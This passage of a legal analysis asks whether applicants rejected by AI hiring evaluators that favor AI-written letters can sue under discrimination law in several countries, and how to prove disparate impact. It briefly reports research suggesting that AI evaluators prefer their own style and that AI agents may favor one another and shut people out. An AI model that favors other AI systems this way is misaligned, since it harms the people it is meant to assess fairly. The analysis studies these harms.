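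| Canadian Charter, section 15 | A trait that is immutable, or changeable only at unacceptable cost to personal identity | *Corbiere v Canada* (1999): living off-reserve counts for members of an Indigenous band | No; separate human rights codes do |
| South African Constitution, section 9 | A trait whose use could impair human dignity or do comparably serious harm | *Harksen v Lane* (1997): being married to an insolvent person counts, though the claimant lost | Yes, mainly through statutes |

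The applicant might well have a "status" under Article 14, because the European Court of Human Rights has accepted traits that are neither innate nor permanent, including the length of a prisoner's sentence. The larger obstacle is that Article 14 applies only in connection with another Convention right, and the Convention contains no right to a job. The closest precedent is *Sidabras v Lithuania* (2004), where a statute barred former KGB officers from a wide range of private-sector work. The court found that the ban was broad enough to affect their private lives, which the Convention protects. Rejection by one hospital would hardly affect an applicant's private life to that degree. In the UK, people can rely on the Convention directly only against public authorities, so an applicant could raise the argument against an NHS hospital but not against a private clinic.

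Article 21 of the EU Charter has an open-ended list of protected grounds, but no Court of Justice ruling has let a job applicant use it against a private employer to add a ground that the directives leave out. In *Egenberger* (2018), the Court held that an applicant could rely on Article 21 against a private employer, in that case a church charity, but the ground was religion, which the employment directive already covers. National law can go further because EU non-discrimination law is only partly harmonised, as *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out. Finland's statute, for example, ends its list with "other personal characteristics" and binds private employers. A Finnish applicant would still have to persuade a court that writing a letter without AI is a personal characteristic.

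Canadian courts would probably not treat writing without AI as a protected ground. A poet who gave up unaided writing would lose some of their identity, but most people applying to be a purchasing clerk would lose much less. The Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to treat even a person's occupation as an analogous ground. Most of the codes that bind private employers protect only the grounds they list. Manitoba's is an exception, because it also covers treating someone according to membership of a group "rather than on the basis of personal merit". That wording fits the applicant's complaint unusually well, if people who write unaided count as a group.

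South Africa may offer the best chance. Its Employment Equity Act covers job applicants, binds private employers and forbids unfair discrimination on "any other arbitrary ground". But in *Naidoo v Parliament* (2020), where parliamentary security staff complained that newer recruits earned more, the Labour Appeal Court read those words narrowly. It required a ground comparable to the listed ones, meaning one whose use could injure human dignity. The applicant could argue that it is degrading to lose a job for using one's own words. A judge might reply that the hospital passed over a letter and expressed no view of the applicant's worth. The Act also requires claimants who rely on an unlisted ground to prove that the employer's conduct was irrational, so evidence that letter style doesn't predict how well clerks do their job would be very important.

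In the United States, the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection lists no protected grounds, so it can reach any distinction between people, but it binds only government bodies. Outside grounds such as race and sex, it usually requires only a rational reason. A public hospital could probably meet that test by saying it wanted to sort several hundred letters quickly. In *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008), the Supreme Court also barred public employees from bringing equal-protection claims about purely individual arbitrary treatment.

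### The choice objection

The obvious objection is that the applicant could have used a chatbot. Traits that people can change, which lawyers call "choice grounds", get weaker protection. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius give the example of *Bah v UK* (2011), in which the European Court of Human Rights considered immigration status in a dispute over social housing. The court still accepted immigration status as a basis for a discrimination claim, but it required less justification from the government because migration usually involves some choice.

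Whether people can choose a trait is an unreliable guide to whether it deserves protection. The law forbids employers to demand that people change their religion, even though they can, but it lets music schools select for talent, which is partly inborn. To explain this, Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius distinguish the core of a person's identity or conscience, which nobody should have to alter, from its outward expression, which the law protects less the further it is from that core. Writing without AI is usually far from the core. It may be closer for someone who avoids AI for religious or ethical reasons, and for some disabled people it may not be a choice.

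Wachter suggests asking whether we can fairly expect people to change the trait, as when an employer wants certain clothes at work or a decision depends on giving up a dog. For the applicant, the answer depends on the facts. A court would notice that free chatbots make it easy to switch to writing with AI. But applicants can choose sensibly only if they know the consequences, and the hospital never told them that unaided letters tend to score lower. If the hospital had asked applicants not to use AI and then scored their letters with a biased evaluator, the objection that they could have used AI would fail, because the hospital would be penalising people for following its instructions.

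### Algorithmic groups

Whether a trait is chosen is only one factor in whether the law protects it. Other factors include prejudice, a history of exclusion, and the vulnerability of the group. People who write without AI have no such history, since nearly everyone wrote that way until a few years ago. The best argument for protecting them is based on future disadvantage. Wachter describes the legal scholar Tarunabh Khaitan's view that a group can deserve protection if it is likely to suffer substantial and lasting disadvantage in several areas of life, even without a long history of it. Laurito and colleagues predict disadvantage of this kind, expecting lost opportunities to leave people with less capital and AI agents that prefer one another to shut people out of business networks. If that happened, unaided writers would start to resemble protected groups, but for now it is a forecast based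 on choices made in the laboratory.

Wachter offers a different route. Software sorts people into what she calls algorithmic groups, some of them familiar, such as dog owners, and others with no name, such as people who scroll at a certain speed. Few of these groups meet the traditional tests. Wachter argues that they can still suffer the harm that anti-discrimination law exists to prevent, which is losing access to jobs, loans and education for reasons outside one's control. She calls a trait "artificially immutable" if a person can't control it in practice because of how the system works. She names five causes:

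- **Opacity:** people don't know what the system measures.
- **Vagueness:** they know roughly, but not enough to act on it.
- **Instability:** the criteria keep changing.
- **Involuntariness and invisibility:** the system uses behavior that people don't notice or can't control, such as eye movements.
- **Lack of a social concept:** no ordinary idea corresponds to the group.

AI–AI bias fits this account only in part. The disadvantaged group, people who wrote the text themselves, is easy to understand, and anyone who hears about the bias can respond to it in minutes. But the individual features that raise a score are harder to see, and they may change whenever the vendor switches models. Self-preference fits much better, because the applicant would have to match an undisclosed model that may change from month to month. The theory therefore helps most against self-preference, the narrower bias,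 for which the evidence is weaker. It is also a proposal for reform, so a claimant could cite it to persuade a court but not as existing law.

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius would instead make the lists semi-closed and combine them with an open possibility of justification, for private firms as well as public bodies. In one of their examples, Dutch insurers charged more for car insurance if a customer's apartment number included a letter, such as 4A. No closed list covers that, and a complaining customer would have to show that the rule hurts, say, an ethnic group. Under a semi-closed list, the customer could challenge the rule itself, and the insurer would have to show that it was necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. The hospital would have to justify its letter scores in the same way. It could easily show that sorting the pile was a legitimate aim, but it would have trouble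 showing that it needed to reward machine style to do so.

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius acknowledge that closed lists have advantages. Firms know in advance what they may not do, elected legislators decide which traits deserve special protection, and courts avoid many trivial complaints. Under an open list, any applicant rejected over a font or a sign-off could try to sue.

### One rejection or hundreds

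Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, doubt that an arbitrary rejection wrongs anyone. A manager who interviews only people who wear purple shoelaces is hiring foolishly, but mostly hurts the firm. This would wrong the applicants only if employers owed it to them to pursue profit efficiently, which is an odd duty. On this view, the hospital may use a silly evaluator as long as it isn't a cover for discrimination on a ground like race.

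Creel and Hellman's view changes when many employers use the same arbitrary rule, such as one about shoelaces. A person rejected by one manager can apply elsewhere, but a person who fails a test that most employers share may be shut out of a whole field of work. Creel and Hellman argue that exclusion on this scale needs a justification whether or not the people excluded belong to a protected group, and that there is none for using an arbitrary tool. This can happen even when employers buy from different vendors, because models that learn from similar data tend to make similar mistakes. The argument applies well to AI–AI bias, since the models tested so far largely favor the same kind of prose.

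This is a moral argument, though, with no obvious place in the law. In a disparate-treatment claim, a court examines one employer at a time, and each hospital can truthfully say that it turned down one applicant for one job. *Sidabras* shows that judges can consider the breadth of an exclusion, but a single statute caused that exclusion, so there was one party to hold responsible.

Creel and Hellman propose randomness as a remedy. Suppose ten of 1,000 applicants are well qualified. One model correctly picks nine of the ten but misses Juan, and another does equally well but misses Alice. If every employer uses the first model, Juan never gets an interview. If each decision goes to a model drawn at random from equally accurate ones, both Juan and Alice get chances, with no loss of accuracy. This would help against self-preference, because the favored style would change from one draw to the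 next. It would do little about a preference that all the models share. To address that, the draw would have to include at least some models that judge human-written text fairly.

### Proving who wrote it

Even if a legislature or court recognised the ground, the applicant would have to show that they belonged to the group. Authorship comes in degrees, but so does disability, so that alone needn't defeat a claim. UK law draws the line for disability at a "substantial" and "long-term" effect on daily activities. A line for authorship would be harder to apply because the trait can change from one document to the next. Someone who writes one letter unaided and asks a chatbot to fix the next would belong to the group only for the first.

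Software that claims to detect AI writing can supply some evidence, but its value depends on how many applicants used AI. Suppose 100 of 400 applicants wrote their letters unaided, and a detector correctly identifies 95 percent of the human letters and 90 percent of the AI ones. It will label 125 letters human, 95 of them correctly, so a "human" label is right 76 percent of the time. That might satisfy a civil court, where the standard of proof is only "more likely than not". But the detector would mislabel five unaided writers as AI users and 30 AI users as unaided. AI-assisted letters are even harder to classify because, as Shan and colleagues found, AI editing doesn't leave the consistent traces that full generation does.

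Drafts and a document's edit history are better evidence, though someone could type out a chatbot's letter by hand and produce a convincing history. The applicant would also need to know how the successful candidates wrote their letters, which only the employer has. EU law eases the burden somewhat, because once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must disprove it. But in *Meister* (2012) the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else or on what criteria, although if the employer refuses to disclose anything, a court may count that against it. Successful candidates have little reason to disclose how much of their letters a machine wrote, and may not know exactly.

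## People who will not or cannot use AI writing tools

Some people write without AI because of their religion, a philosophical belief or a disability. The law already protects these reasons, so a court wouldn't need to recognise a new protected ground. But an applicant would still have to prove their reason and connect it to the employer's decision to reject them, which is hard if the employer never knew about it.

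### Religious objections in the United States

Title VII defines religion to include "all aspects of religious observance and practice, as well as belief". Congress added this definition in 1972 and required employers to accommodate religious practices unless that would cause "undue hardship" to the business. If an applicant's faith requires them to write their own letters, the statute therefore covers that practice.

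The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, reads the law's definition of religion broadly. The definition can include sincere moral or ethical beliefs held by few people and outside any organised religion (Mollman, 2026, *Can you get a religious exemption from using AI at work?*), but not personal preferences or political or economic views (Osmonbekov, 2026, *As bosses push workers to use AI*). For example, an objection that AI companies have too much power is political, while a belief that God forbids passing off a machine's words as one's own is religious. The belief doesn't have to match official teaching. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical of May 2026 warned about AI without telling Catholics to avoid it, but an individual Catholic could still sincerely believe that using it is wrong.

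Two American employees are known to have obtained religious exemptions from using AI at work. Erin Maus, a software engineer and Unitarian Universalist, got one in May 2026, and David Durman, a research administrator at the University of Kentucky, got one in September. Durman is a humanist who objects to "offloading" thought and decisions to generative AI but does not object to autocorrect. The university excused him from using AI himself, but Mollman reports that he may still have to submit documents through websites that run on AI and work with colleagues who use it.

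Both employers agreed voluntarily, so neither case sets a precedent, as Nugent points out in *The right to not use AI at work* (2026). *Employers Should Prepare for Religious Objections to Workplace AI Use*, published by the law firm FordHarrison in June 2026, says that no appellate court had directly addressed a request of this kind. No American or British court appears to have ruled on one since.

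The closest precedent is *EEOC v. Consol Energy* (2017), in which a mine worker, Butcher, refused to clock in with a hand scanner because he associated it with the Mark of the Beast in the Book of Revelation. The company wouldn't let him skip the scan, although it let two workers with hand injuries type in their personnel numbers instead, according to Baker Donelson's *Employers Be Wary of Judging Sincerely Held Beliefs*. A jury awarded Butcher $150,000, and a judge added almost $450,000 for economic losses. On appeal, the company argued that he had misunderstood his own religion. The court replied that neither it nor the employer could question "the correctness or even the plausibility" of his beliefs, according to Fisher Phillips' *Mark of the Beast Workplace Concerns Lead to Half Million Dollar Verdict*. A hospital therefore could not defeat a religious objection to chatbot-written letters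 by arguing that they aren't really lies.

### What an accommodation may cost

For decades, many courts let employers refuse any religious accommodation that cost more than a trivial amount. The U.S. Supreme Court changed this in *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), a case about a postal worker who would not deliver parcels on Sundays. The justices held unanimously that an employer refusing an accommodation must show it would result in "substantial increased costs in relation to the conduct of its particular ...". Colleagues' resentment of religious accommodation doesn't count as a hardship, and an employer that rejects one arrangement has to consider others.

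The hospital could have a recruiter read the objector's letter, or have the software score only the CV. Either would take a few minutes, which is unlikely to be a substantial cost for a hospital. The hospital would have a better defence if the job required AI. FordHarrison suggests that an employer may be able to refuse an accommodation where AI is essential to the role or built into a core business system. If the hospital orders all its supplies through an AI system, it could argue that the applicant couldn't do a clerk's work. But many people who refuse to let a chatbot write for them would be willing to order supplies through one, so the hospital would have to ask whether the applicant objects to that use too.

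### What the employer must know

Maus, Durman and Butcher all told their employers about their objections, but an applicant who doesn't know that the software favors AI-written prose has no reason to mention an objection.

In *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Abercrombie & Fitch Stores, Inc.* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of Samantha Elauf, a Muslim who wore a headscarf to an interview at a clothing store. The interviewer rated her good enough to hire and guessed that the scarf was religious, but a manager turned her down because the dress code banned "caps". Elauf hadn't asked for an exception. The Court held that she didn't need to show that the company actually knew she needed one, only that her need was a motivating factor in its decision, so even an unconfirmed suspicion can be enough. The company also couldn't defend itself by saying that the dress code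 applied to everyone, because Title VII requires neutral policies to give way to religious practice.

However, the majority left open in a footnote whether an employer can be liable if it never suspected that the practice was religious. Justice Alito would have required actual knowledge. He thought it would be "very strange" to hold the store liable if its interviewer had taken the scarf for ordinary clothing. Justice Thomas, who dissented in part, also objected to punishing an employer that had no idea a practice was religious.

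### An applicant whose employer was never told

Suppose the applicant for the clerk's job believes that sending a machine's words under their own name is bearing false witness, which the Ten Commandments forbid. The application mentions neither religion nor AI. The software scores the letter 5.5 and rejects it without anyone at the hospital reading it. The table applies the elements of a disparate-treatment claim under Title VII to these facts.

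| Element | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital refused to hire the applicant | Met | The software applied the hospital's own threshold |
| Writing unaided was a religious practice | Met if the belief is sincere | Courts don't judge whether the belief is correct |
| Writing unaided lowered the score | Doubtful | Only tests of this particular software could establish it |
| The practice was a motivating factor | Very doubtful | Nobody at the hospital knew or suspected |
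| Accommodation would cause undue hardship, which the hospital must prove | Probably not met | A recruiter could read the letter in minutes |

The applicant's best argument on motive is that the hospital chose a tool that reacts to the practice itself, much as the store reacted to the scarf. But *Abercrombie* describes the unlawful motive as a desire to avoid an accommodation, and the hospital didn't know there was anything to accommodate. It knew less than Alito's interviewer, who could see the scarf. The disparate-treatment claim would probably fail. That would leave a disparate-impact claim, for which the applicant would need evidence about a group.

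The choice of claim also affects the remedy. If the applicant proved disparate treatment, a court could order the hospital to hire them and pay lost wages, plus compensatory and punitive damages, which federal law caps at a combined $300,000 for the largest employers. If the hospital showed that it would have rejected the applicant anyway, for example because an unbiased score would still have been below six, the court could only declare the violation, forbid the hospital from repeating it and award legal fees. A successful disparate-impact claim can bring lost wages and a court order, but no compensatory or punitive damages.

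An applicant who does know about the bias would be wise to raise the objection with the hospital's staff before applying. Putting it in the letter is riskier because it is unclear whether an employer "knows" something that only its software has processed, and *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* suggests that the statement itself might count against the applicant.

### Philosophical belief in Britain

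The Equality Act protects philosophical beliefs as well as religion. The test for which beliefs qualify comes from *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), in which an employee claimed he lost his job because he believed in a moral duty to limit climate change. The Employment Appeal Tribunal set out five criteria. A settled objection to AI could meet them, depending on its content.

1. **The person must genuinely hold the belief.** Years of avoiding AI tools would be good evidence.
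2. **It must be a belief, not an opinion based on the information currently available.** "Chatbots make too many mistakes" fails, because a better chatbot would change the speaker's mind. "People owe each other their own words" would survive any improvement in the technology. Fear isn't enough either. In a case that Local Government Lawyer reports in *Fear of catching Covid-19 not a philosophical belief*, a tribunal refused to protect an employee who stayed away from work because she was afraid of infection.
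3. **It must concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour.** Honesty and responsibility for one's own decisions probably qualify, but a dislike of chatbot prose doesn't.
4. **It must be cogent, serious, cohesive and important.** This may be the hardest for an objector who uses machine translation or accepts a phone's suggested replies. Durman's distinction between autocorrect and generative AI is the kind of line a tribunal would want to hear explained. In *AB v CD Ltd* (2025), a claimant relied on a belief in freedom, dignity and bodily autonomy, and lost after the tribunal found that parts of it lacked cohesion or cogency.
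5. **It must be worthy of respect in a democratic society and compatible with other people's dignity and rights.** Writing one's own letters easily meets this.

Tribunals don't accept every principled belief as protected. Kingsley Napley's *Efficiency in the public sector* (2016) describes a police employee who believed in the proper use of public money. The first tribunal accepted that his belief was genuine and worthy of respect but rejected it on the other three criteria, though the appeal tribunal sent the case back. *Gray v Mulberry* (2019) involved a belief closer to one about authorship. An employee of the fashion company who wrote in her spare time refused to sign a contract giving it rights in her work, and said she believed people have a moral right to own what they create. The tribunal found that this belief lacked the necessary cogency. The Court of Appeal ruled against her on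 another point, holding that she had refused because she thought the contract's wording didn't protect her own interests, not because of her belief.

Someone with a protected belief can still lose a discrimination claim. In *Mackereth v Department for Work and Pensions* (2022), a doctor who assessed benefit claimants refused to use transgender people's preferred pronouns. The appeal tribunal found that his beliefs were protected but upheld the finding that his employer's response was lawful, as Crossland Solicitors explain in *Philosophical belief*.

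The applicant would have trouble proving direct discrimination, because the evaluator gives the same low score to an unaided letter from someone with no objection to AI. Section 19 of the Equality Act, on indirect discrimination, fits better. The applicant would have to identify a "provision, criterion or practice" that the hospital applies to everyone, here the six-point threshold. They would also have to show that it puts people who share the belief at a particular disadvantage and that the applicant suffered that disadvantage. The hospital could still try to justify the threshold, but it couldn't defend itself by saying it didn't know about the belief. On this point, the applicant is better off in Britain than under Title VII's disparate treatment rule.

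However, an unusual belief makes group disadvantage hard to prove. In *Gray*, the appeal tribunal held that the claimant couldn't prove it because there was no evidence that anyone else shared her belief. An applicant could more easily rely on an established religious teaching against AI authorship than on a personal philosophy. An applicant who won the claim could get compensation with no upper limit. But if the hospital didn't intend to discriminate, the tribunal must first consider whether a declaration or a recommendation would be enough.

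### Disability

Some disabled people can write a letter themselves but can't easily use a chatbot to do it. A blind applicant's screen reader may not work with the chatbot's website. A person with a learning disability may be able to write their own letter but not check a chatbot's draft for invented qualifications. Someone who has had a psychotic episode may have been told by a doctor to avoid chatbots.

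For people who cannot use AI writing tools because of a disability, the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 has a more suitable provision than anything in Title VII. It bars selection criteria that "screen out or tend to screen out" a disabled person, unless the employer shows that the criteria are job-related and consistent with business necessity. The provision covers "an individual" as well as a class, so one applicant can sue without statistics about a group. In 2022 guidance that it removed from its website in 2025, the EEOC gave the example that a chatbot that rejects everyone with a long gap in employment might unlawfully screen out an applicant whose gap was due to treatment for a disability.

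The provision doesn't expressly require the employer to know about the disability, unlike the Act's separate duty to accommodate, which covers only "known" limitations. The Court contrasted that wording with Title VII's in *Abercrombie*. A disabled applicant whom the hospital's software rejected would therefore have a better claim than the religious objector, if they could prove that the disability kept them from using AI and that they lost the points because they wrote the letter without it. The hospital would then have to show that its letter scores measure something a purchasing clerk needs.

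No ruling on such a claim appears to exist. A recent New Jersey lawsuit involves a medical objection to AI, but it concerns surveillance. According to Tech Times UK's *Remote Employee Fired After Refusing To Be Photographed by an AI Tool* (2026), a remote worker says her employer fired her for refusing software that took about 160 webcam photographs a day. Her doctor had cited anxiety and lupus flare-ups.

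In Britain, employers must make reasonable adjustments when a practice puts a disabled applicant at a substantial disadvantage. In *Government Legal Service v Brookes* (2017), an applicant with Asperger's syndrome asked in advance to give short written answers instead of taking a multiple-choice test of judgment. The employer refused, and she narrowly failed the test. She won her case and £860 in compensation. The duty doesn't apply if the employer didn't know, and couldn't reasonably have been expected to know, about the disability and the disadvantage. An applicant who said nothing would have to rely on a claim of indirect discrimination instead.

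Many other disabled people rely on AI to write. It can correct a dyslexic applicant's spelling, turn a few dictated phrases into a letter for someone who can't type, or help a person who has lost words after a stroke. AI–AI bias may favor these applicants, who might once have been denied interviews because of their own prose. If they outnumber the disabled people who can't use AI, disabled applicants as a group could gain from the bias, which would undermine a group claim but not an individual screen-out claim. They also complicate any attempt to protect human-written text, because an employer that banned or marked down AI help with cover letters might have to make exceptions for disabled applicants.

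### An exception for one person

A religious objector wins because the hospital failed to accommodate a religious practice, so the court doesn't have to decide whether preferring AI prose is wrong in itself. The remedy is usually an exception. Durman told Osmonbekov, "My exemption doesn't apply to other employees." In Britain, tribunals have been limited since 2015 to recommendations for the claimant's own benefit. A screen-out claim goes further because it depends on whether the letter score is related to the job, but the hospital could still respond by giving disabled applicants another way to apply.

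The hospital's cheapest response to all these claims would be to add a box to the application form for anyone whose religion, belief or disability keeps them from using AI. A recruiter would read those applicants' letters, and the software would score the rest. An applicant who wrote unaided out of pride, habit or thrift would still get 5.5. Some of these applicants might tick the box anyway, and FordHarrison advises employers to question a belief's sincerity only when they have an objective reason. None of these laws would require the hospital to replace the evaluator, but it might find that cheaper if enough people ticked the box, and the change would help everyone who writes without AI.

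## Disparate impact, step by step

A disparate-impact claim suits the hospital's applicant better than a disparate-treatment claim, because the applicant doesn't have to prove intent and writing without AI doesn't have to be a protected ground. The applicant would argue that the hospital's letter scores exclude more people of one race, color, religion, sex or national origin than of another. The Supreme Court recognized such claims in *Griggs*, and in 1991 Congress wrote the steps for proving them into Title VII, at 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(k).

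The applicant has to prove that a particular practice causes a disparity. The hospital must then prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Even if it does, the applicant can still win by identifying an alternative that would meet the hospital's needs with less disparity, if the hospital refuses to adopt it. The EEOC's 2023 guidance, *Select Issues*, applies these steps to hiring software. The agency took it down in 2025 as the federal government turned against disparate impact, but the statute hasn't changed.

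### Naming the practice

The applicant should challenge the rule that rejects any letter scoring under six, because "the hospital uses AI" is too vague to count as a particular practice. Under the EEOC guidance, any measure that an employer uses as a basis for a hiring decision is a "selection procedure", and the employer may be responsible for it even if a vendor designed it.

The hospital can't defend the rule by showing that its final hires are balanced. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), about 54 percent of Black candidates and 80 percent of white candidates passed a written test for promotion. The state then promoted a larger share of its Black candidates than its white ones. The Supreme Court held that these promotions didn't excuse the test, because people who failed it were no longer considered for promotion.

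Some software gives a single score for the whole application. If nobody can separate the letter's effect from the CV's, the statute lets a court treat the whole process as one practice. This makes the claim easier to plead but not easier to prove, because wording affects scores less when the evaluator also sees a CV.

### Who writes without AI

If the evaluator marks down letters written without AI, it disadvantages groups whose members are less likely to use AI to write. The evidence on who uses AI to write is patchy, and it suggests that some groups use it more and others less.

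*When AI Met Gender*, a King's College London report by Seo and Chung, says that women use generative AI less than men. They attribute this partly to lower confidence and a stronger sense of the risks, and add that care work leaves women less time to learn the tools. But the gap may be closing. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by OpenAI and academic economists, found that the share of users with typically female first names rose from 37 percent in January 2024 to 52 percent in July 2025.

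Age differences are larger. In a Pew Research Center survey from early 2025, 58 percent of American adults under 30 had used ChatGPT, compared with 25 percent of those aged 50 to 64 and 10 percent of those 65 and over.

Pew reported in January 2025 that 31 percent of Black and Hispanic teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, compared with 22 percent of white teenagers. If these habits last into working life, AI–AI bias would favor Black and Hispanic applicants on average, the opposite of what a civil rights lawyer would expect. People who write in a second language also have more reason to use AI. Kobak and colleagues searched biomedical abstracts for words that chatbots overuse and found stronger signs of AI use in papers from China and South Korea than in papers from Britain and Australia. There is little comparable data on disability, and disabled people could plausibly use AI either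 more or less than others.

The applicant needs to know what share of each group applying for this job wrote the letter with AI, and none of these figures measures that. 60-year-olds who apply for office jobs online probably use chatbots more than other 60-year-olds. Use has also grown since 2025, so some of the gaps may have narrowed.

### Why the four-fifths rule rarely catches it

Suppose the software shortlists a share b of the people who write unaided, and shortlists AI users 1 + a times as often. If a share p of a group uses AI, the group's overall rate is b(1 − p) + b(1 + a)p, which simplifies to b(1 + ap). Dividing group B's rate by group A's cancels out b:

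ratio = (1 + a·pB) / (1 + a·pA)

In the simulation by Xu and colleagues, the shortlisting advantage was as high as a = 0.6. At that value, if 70 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B use AI, the ratio is 1.24 / 1.42, or 0.87. That is above 0.8, so it passes the four-fifths rule despite a 30-point gap in AI use and a large bias. The ratio would fall below 0.8 only if fewer than 23 percent of group B used AI.

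The gap is widest when everyone in group A uses AI and nobody in group B does. The ratio is then 1 / (1 + a), which is below 0.8 only if a is more than 0.25. At the lowest value of a in the same simulation, 0.23, the ratio would be 0.81 and pass even in this case.

With Pew's age figures and a = 0.6, the selection rate for people aged 50 to 64 would be 85 percent of the rate for people under 30. For people over 65 it would be 79 percent, just below the four-fifths threshold. But few people over 65 apply for clerks' jobs, and a court would be more likely to compare applicants over 40 with those under 40, whose rates would be closer together.

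Suppose letter scores follow a bell curve and AI writing raises them by half a standard deviation. The bias in points is then the same everywhere, but its effect on selection rates depends on how strict the employer is.

| Unaided letters that pass | AI-written letters that pass | Advantage a | Ratio if 70% and 40% use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 91% | 0.14 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 69% | 0.38 | 0.91 |
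| 20% | 37% | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 5% | 13% | 1.52 | 0.78 |

Only the employer in the bottom row, which rejects almost everyone, fails the rule. As chatbots make it easier to apply for jobs, employers get more applications for each opening and have to set stricter cut-offs, so more of them could fail it.

The formula assumes that both groups are equally qualified and that AI helps both equally. The second assumption may be wrong. *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (Dunham, 2026) reports that Johns Hopkins researchers found chatbots gave less formal and less complex replies to language associated with women. The evaluators that Pagan and colleagues tested gave higher scores to longer words, so a woman might gain less from the same tool. Even if 70 percent of both sexes used AI, a benefit of 0.6 for men and 0.4 for women would make the ratio 0.90.

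### A small gap in a large pool

A gap that passes the four-fifths rule can still be far too large to be a coincidence. The usual test divides the difference between two selection rates by its standard error, which is roughly how much the difference would vary by luck:

z = (sA − sB) / √[s(1 − s)(1/nA + 1/nB)]

Here sA and sB are the two groups' selection rates, nA and nB are their numbers of applicants, and s is the selection rate for both groups combined. A result of 1.96 or more would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time, counting gaps in either direction.

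Suppose that 10,000 people from each group apply, and 20 percent of unaided letters pass. With the same bias as before (a = 0.6) and the same use of AI (70 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B), the software shortlists 2,840 people from group A and 2,480 from group B. The rates differ by 3.6 percentage points with a standard error of 0.62 points, so z is about 5.8, and chance alone would almost never produce a difference that large.

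The hospital had only a few hundred applicants. With 200 in each group, the same bias would give a z of 0.8, which is not statistically significant. The applicant would need about 1,160 people per group to reach 1.96, which would probably require several years of the hospital's records.

Courts disagree about which test matters. The Supreme Court suggested in 1977 that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations is suspicious. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a federal appeals court considered a drug test that about 99 percent of Black police officers and an even larger share of white officers passed. The ratio of the pass rates was far above 0.8, but the court held that statistical significance was enough to establish a disparity. In its guidance, the EEOC calls the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb" and says that smaller differences may count when an employer makes many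 selections. A stricter approach counts a disparity only if it fails both tests. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) took this approach to the game-based hiring tools sold by the vendor pymetrics. A claim about AI–AI bias would do much better in a court that follows *Jones*.

### How pooling jobs hides a disparity

An applicant whose sample is too small might want the vendor's records from all its customers. Combining those records would solve that problem, but it could hide a real disparity.

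Bommasani and colleagues had data on about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Across all of them, the software recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.90, so the vendor passes. When the researchers examined each position separately, as federal guidelines require, 10.6 percent of the positions they could test had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and these positions received about 26 percent of all applications from Black people. (Stanford HAI gives the 26 percent as a share of applicants, but in the paper it is a share of applications. About 31 percent of Black applicants applied for at least one such position.)

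The pooled figure looks better because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Stanford HAI gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Employers may never see these gaps because many ask a vendor only whether its tool has passed an audit (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). New York City's hiring-software law requires audits, and the city's guidance lets vendors pool data from several employers for them.

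Testing hundreds of positions one by one, however, will show some disparities by chance, because a significance test at the usual level raises a false alarm in up to one case in 20. Bommasani and colleagues found an adverse impact on Black applicants in 17.6 percent of positions before correcting for this and 10.6 percent after. They also had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 applicants reported being of a given race. A claimant with data from several similar jobs could measure the gap within each job and then combine the results. This would keep differences in who applies for which job from distorting the result, though gaps in opposite directions would still cancel out.

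### Traces of identity in the text

Two groups could use chatbots equally and still get different scores if the evaluator reacts to signs of identity in the writing. Laurito and colleagues suspect that AI–AI bias combines this effect with a response to machine style, but they couldn't separate the two.

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) give a reason to take the role of identity seriously. They showed models statements in African American English or Standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked what jobs the speakers did. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. The effect is likely to be weaker in cover letters, where most people avoid dialect, but an evaluator might still pick up traces of dialect. The games that Bommasani and colleagues studied contained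 no obvious demographic information, and the vendor tried to remove bias from every model, yet adverse impact still occurred for some positions.

Newer evidence complicates this theory, because AI prose can also carry markers of gender. *Automating inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, had six models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, with a randomly assigned gender in each prompt. After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier still identified the intended gender 81 percent of the time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026). A woman who pays for AI to write her letter may therefore still send one that reads as a woman's.

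Evaluators use that information differently depending on the job. The average gap between men and women was close to zero, but women did worse in some male-dominated occupations and better in some female-dominated ones. In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), the AI researcher Carlos Carrasco Farré explains that a woman was 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screening in occupations where fewer than 10 percent of workers are women. With that gap, the ratio of women's pass rate to men's is 0.90 if men pass at 50 percent, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, but 0.76 if men pass at 20 percent, which fails it.

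Which group is disfavored also depends on the model. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 13 models on résumé screening. Only GPT-3.5 favored men, by 1.9 percentage points. Ten others favored women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points, and two showed no clear preference. GPT-3.5 was also the only model that favored white applicants. An applicant who relies on proxies therefore can't assume that the evaluator disfavors the group employers have traditionally excluded, and would have to test the employer's model on the job in question. Title VII also protects men and white people, so the claimant could be a man or a white applicant.

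### Showing that the score caused the gap

The applicant doesn't have to explain why one group scores lower. If the hospital's records show that women pass the six-point threshold less often than similarly qualified men, the threshold counts as the cause of the disparity. AI–AI bias is only a possible explanation for the lower scores, so the applicant may not need to prove who used a chatbot, which would be the hardest fact to establish.

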